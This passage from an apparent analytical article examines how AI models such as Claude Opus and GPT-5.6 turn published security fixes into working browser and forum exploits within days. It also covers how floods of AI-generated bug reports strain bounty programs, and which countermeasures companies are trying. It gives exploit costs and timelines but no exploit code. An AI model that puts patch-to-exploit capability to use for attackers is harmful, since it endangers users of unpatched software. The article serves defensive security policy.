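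Discord's copy of Chrome was nine major versions out of date, which made it an easier target than a current browser. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* puts the full cost at about $6,283, which leaves $4,000 for everything except the AI. If all of that was for Pedhapati's work, it comes to $200 an hour and is considerably more than the cost of the model.

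About three months later, Pedhapati described a second test, on a recent version of Chrome, in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra completed the attack in three days for $1,596.89 with "limited nudges". That was 30% cheaper than the April test and took less than half as long, even though the target was harder. He doesn't say how many hours he put in, though his own labor was the largest cost the first time.

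Only one of the three models in the second test succeeded. Pedhapati stopped the other two, Grok 4.5 and a less powerful setting of GPT-5.6 Sol, when they got stuck. He had told all three to study security fixes that Chrome's developers had published, so the test measured how well a model can turn a known fix into an attack, not whether it can find a flaw nobody knows about.

Other researchers report similar abilities with similar limits. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) describes giving GPT-5.2 a hard task involving a small JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs the kind of code used on websites. One AI agent solved it in just over three hours for about $50, but he ran four agents at once, so the true cost was closer to $150. He cautions that the interpreter has far less code than a major browser's. Software developer Simon Willison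 quotes a paper on a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents were "not yet reliable across all targets" but could already exploit a meaningful share of real flaws.

### Less time after a fix

A public fix helps attackers as well as users, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Coordinated disclosure has always carried this risk, but turning a fix into an attack used to take skill and time, and many users would install the update before anyone managed it. Pedhapati now thinks anyone who can pay for enough computing could plausibly turn fixes into attacks for a lot of other software too.

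This weakens the waiting periods that researchers and companies have agreed on, the best known of which is 90 days. Some, like Discourse's, start after a fix is released and protect users only if attackers can't work out the details themselves. If an attack takes one to three days to build, someone who started from Discourse's advisory on 28 July could have had one by the end of the month. Hacktron may have published 43 days too early under Discourse's rules, but forum owners probably lost less than 43 days of protection.

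Other waiting periods cover the time before a fix exists, and they work only if nobody else finds the flaw. Calif, a security research firm, had Claude attack a new browser called Ladybird, and Claude succeeded within a few hours. The firm believed it was first, but then learned that another researcher had found the same flaw a few days earlier, reported it and gotten it fixed. This is only one case, but such coincidences should become more common as more people use similar models to examine the same code. A company that spends three months on a repair therefore has less reason to assume that only the person who reported the flaw knows about it.

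The forum break-in partly supports the worry about time. The researchers turned an existing fix into a working attack in about two days. But the fix had been available for at least 67 days, long enough for a specialist to do the same in several weeks without AI, so the slow update had already put the forum in danger. AI makes much shorter delays dangerous too, perhaps even the two days Discourse needed to prepare its own fix.

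OpenAI's login flaw doesn't fit this pattern at all, because there was no public fix for an attacker to study.

Opus 5's release also affects how companies should rate flaws. On the morning of 24 July, an engineer who had tested the image flaw with the best Claude model the researchers had used might reasonably have called it hard to exploit. A day later that was wrong, although the software hadn't changed. In September, the standard public estimate still put the chance of an attack at about 0.3%. Companies that postpone a repair because an attack looks too difficult now need to recheck that judgment whenever a stronger model comes out.

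### More reports, good and bad

HackerOne received 76% more reports in the year to March 2026 than in the year before, according to the Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026). The share describing real flaws stayed at about 25%. For every 100 reports it used to receive, about 25 of them valid, it now receives 176, about 44 valid and 132 invalid. Companies get more valid reports, but their reviewers have far more to read to find them.

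Bugcrowd handles OpenAI's reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or poor. This short surge isn't directly comparable with HackerOne's annual figure. There is no public figure for OpenAI's own program.

AI Directory's *AI generated bug reports overwhelm bug bounty programs* attributes the reports to beginners trying bug hunting for the first time, experienced researchers whose AI agents have misled them, and people who build systems that scan for flaws and submit reports automatically. Someone in any of these groups may sincerely believe a false report. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, calls many of these reports "fake", which makes them sound more deliberate than they probably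 are.

Several programs have closed, paused or changed their terms. Most of the table comes from *AI Bug Bounty in 2026* (2026), a post on a site for software developers. *Computing* also covers curl and Nextcloud.

| Program | What changed | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| libxml2, a library for reading data files | Stopped accepting reports that had to stay secret until a fix | June 2025 | Maintainers had too little time |
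| curl, a tool for transferring data | Ended payments, then returned to HackerOne without them | January–February 2026 | Fewer than 5% of reports were legitimate |
| Django, a web framework | Changed how people submit reports | Early 2026 | Too many reports for volunteers |
| Internet Bug Bounty, for open-source software | Paused new reports | 27 March 2026 | Discovery was outpacing repair |
| Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers | Paused its bounty | April 2026 | Lost its outside funding |
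| Nextcloud, file-sharing software | Paused its bounty | April 2026 | Too many poor reports |

The curl project and the Internet Bug Bounty stopped for nearly opposite reasons. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, complained of "never-ending slop" that took a lot of effort to disprove. The Internet Bug Bounty had too many real discoveries. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it to people who found flaws and only 20% for fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that HackerOne said this balance had to change because AI was making flaws easier to find.

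Better screening would help curl, but it wouldn't help a project that already has more confirmed flaws than its developers can fix. libheif may be nearing that point after this year's jump in reported flaws, though it isn't known how many were found with AI.

Most of the programs in the table serve open-source projects with volunteers or small budgets, but companies are under pressure too. The security company Sophos writes in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that valid reports were always a fairly small share of the total and that AI has made this much worse. In 2025, about 420 researchers took part in its program, and it paid $59,400 for a little over 52 reports. But companies can hire more reviewers, and OpenAI took the opposite approach to curl in November by raising its rewards.

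We can learn little from Hacktron's report about how well OpenAI copes with this volume, because the report was easy to recognize as serious and came from established researchers with friends at the company. An unknown person sending a correct but less obviously serious report could have had a very different experience.

PromptArmor's valid report got lost at Bugcrowd in December 2025, three months before the surge Bugcrowd described. Reviewers were already making that kind of mistake, and more reports give them less time to avoid it.

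### What companies are trying

Some companies now use AI to sort incoming reports, according to AI Directory. AI Directory gives no error rates, which matter more than the work saved. Suppose a filter removed 90% of HackerOne's invalid reports and wrongly rejected 5% of the valid ones. Reviewers would have about 55 of 176 reports left to read, but they would miss two real flaws. If one of them gave access to employees' accounts, missing it would outweigh the work saved. A person could recheck a sample of the rejected reports, and all those that mention exposed accounts or personal data.

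**Asking for proof** is a simpler filter, and OpenAI already required it for claims of escaping ChatGPT's sandbox. Running a demonstration is usually faster than debating a confidently written claim. But PromptArmor's report included reproduction steps and was still rejected, so proof helps only if someone competent tests it. Strict requirements can also tempt researchers to access other people's accounts to get proof.

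AI also makes good demonstrations easier to produce. This should help honest researchers who can find a flaw but lack the skill to prove it, while people who submit whatever a model outputs will still have no working demonstration.

Reputation thresholds and background checks would have let Hacktron's researchers through easily. AI Directory reports that companies are introducing stricter checks but doesn't say what the checks have achieved. The obvious drawback is that they can keep out skilled newcomers, like those who responded to Google's higher bounties. A company could let new researchers submit only one report at a time until one proves valid. That would limit mass submissions without shutting anyone out.

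Ending payments, as curl did, removes the reason for sending in low-effort guesses. It may not drive away many serious researchers if rewards matter as little as Sridhar and Ng found, but they studied the size of bounties, not what happens when they end. It isn't yet clear whether curl's new arrangement has worked.

**AI-assisted patching** is meant for projects with more real flaws than they can repair. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits founded Patch the Planet to help open-source developers fix the flaws found in their code. More than 30 projects have joined, including curl, Go and Python, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* adds that HackerOne and Calif helped develop it, and that OpenAI has updated a Codex plugin for finding and fixing flaws. In November OpenAI announced a system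 intended to handle everything from finding a flaw to patching it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Announces Pipeline to Find, Exploit and Patch Software Flaws* (2026).

These plans are promising, but the reports on them give no figures for how many fixes developers have accepted or how often an AI-written fix has caused a new problem. The plans also cover only writing patches, not installing them. The fix the forum needed already existed, so writing patches faster would have helped only if it had also gotten the corrected library onto the server.

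Shorter deadlines would press slow companies to act, and they make sense for a login or website that a company can repair on its own servers. They are riskier for software that customers install. The Zero Day Initiative's median wait for a fix was more than three months, so a general 30-day limit would make many flaws public before users could install a fix. libxml2's maintainers have gone furthest by refusing to keep reports secret, but they did so because they were overworked, not because they had found secrecy useless.

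A company could instead set separate deadlines for fixing the flaw and for publishing the details. The publishing deadline could be short, since attackers can learn a lot from the fix anyway and users need to know that the fix is urgent.

**Automatic updates** have the strongest support from Hacktron's case. By mid-September, Discourse had patched the forums it hosts, according to rootxharsh and colleagues, who were still urging people running their own forums to rebuild them. If AI can produce an attack in a few days, relying on every owner to update by hand is too slow.

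Automatic updates can introduce new flaws, as libheif 1.22.0 did. Operators can limit the damage by updating a few machines first and running image software in a sandbox. The sandbox also gives some protection in the days before a fix arrives.
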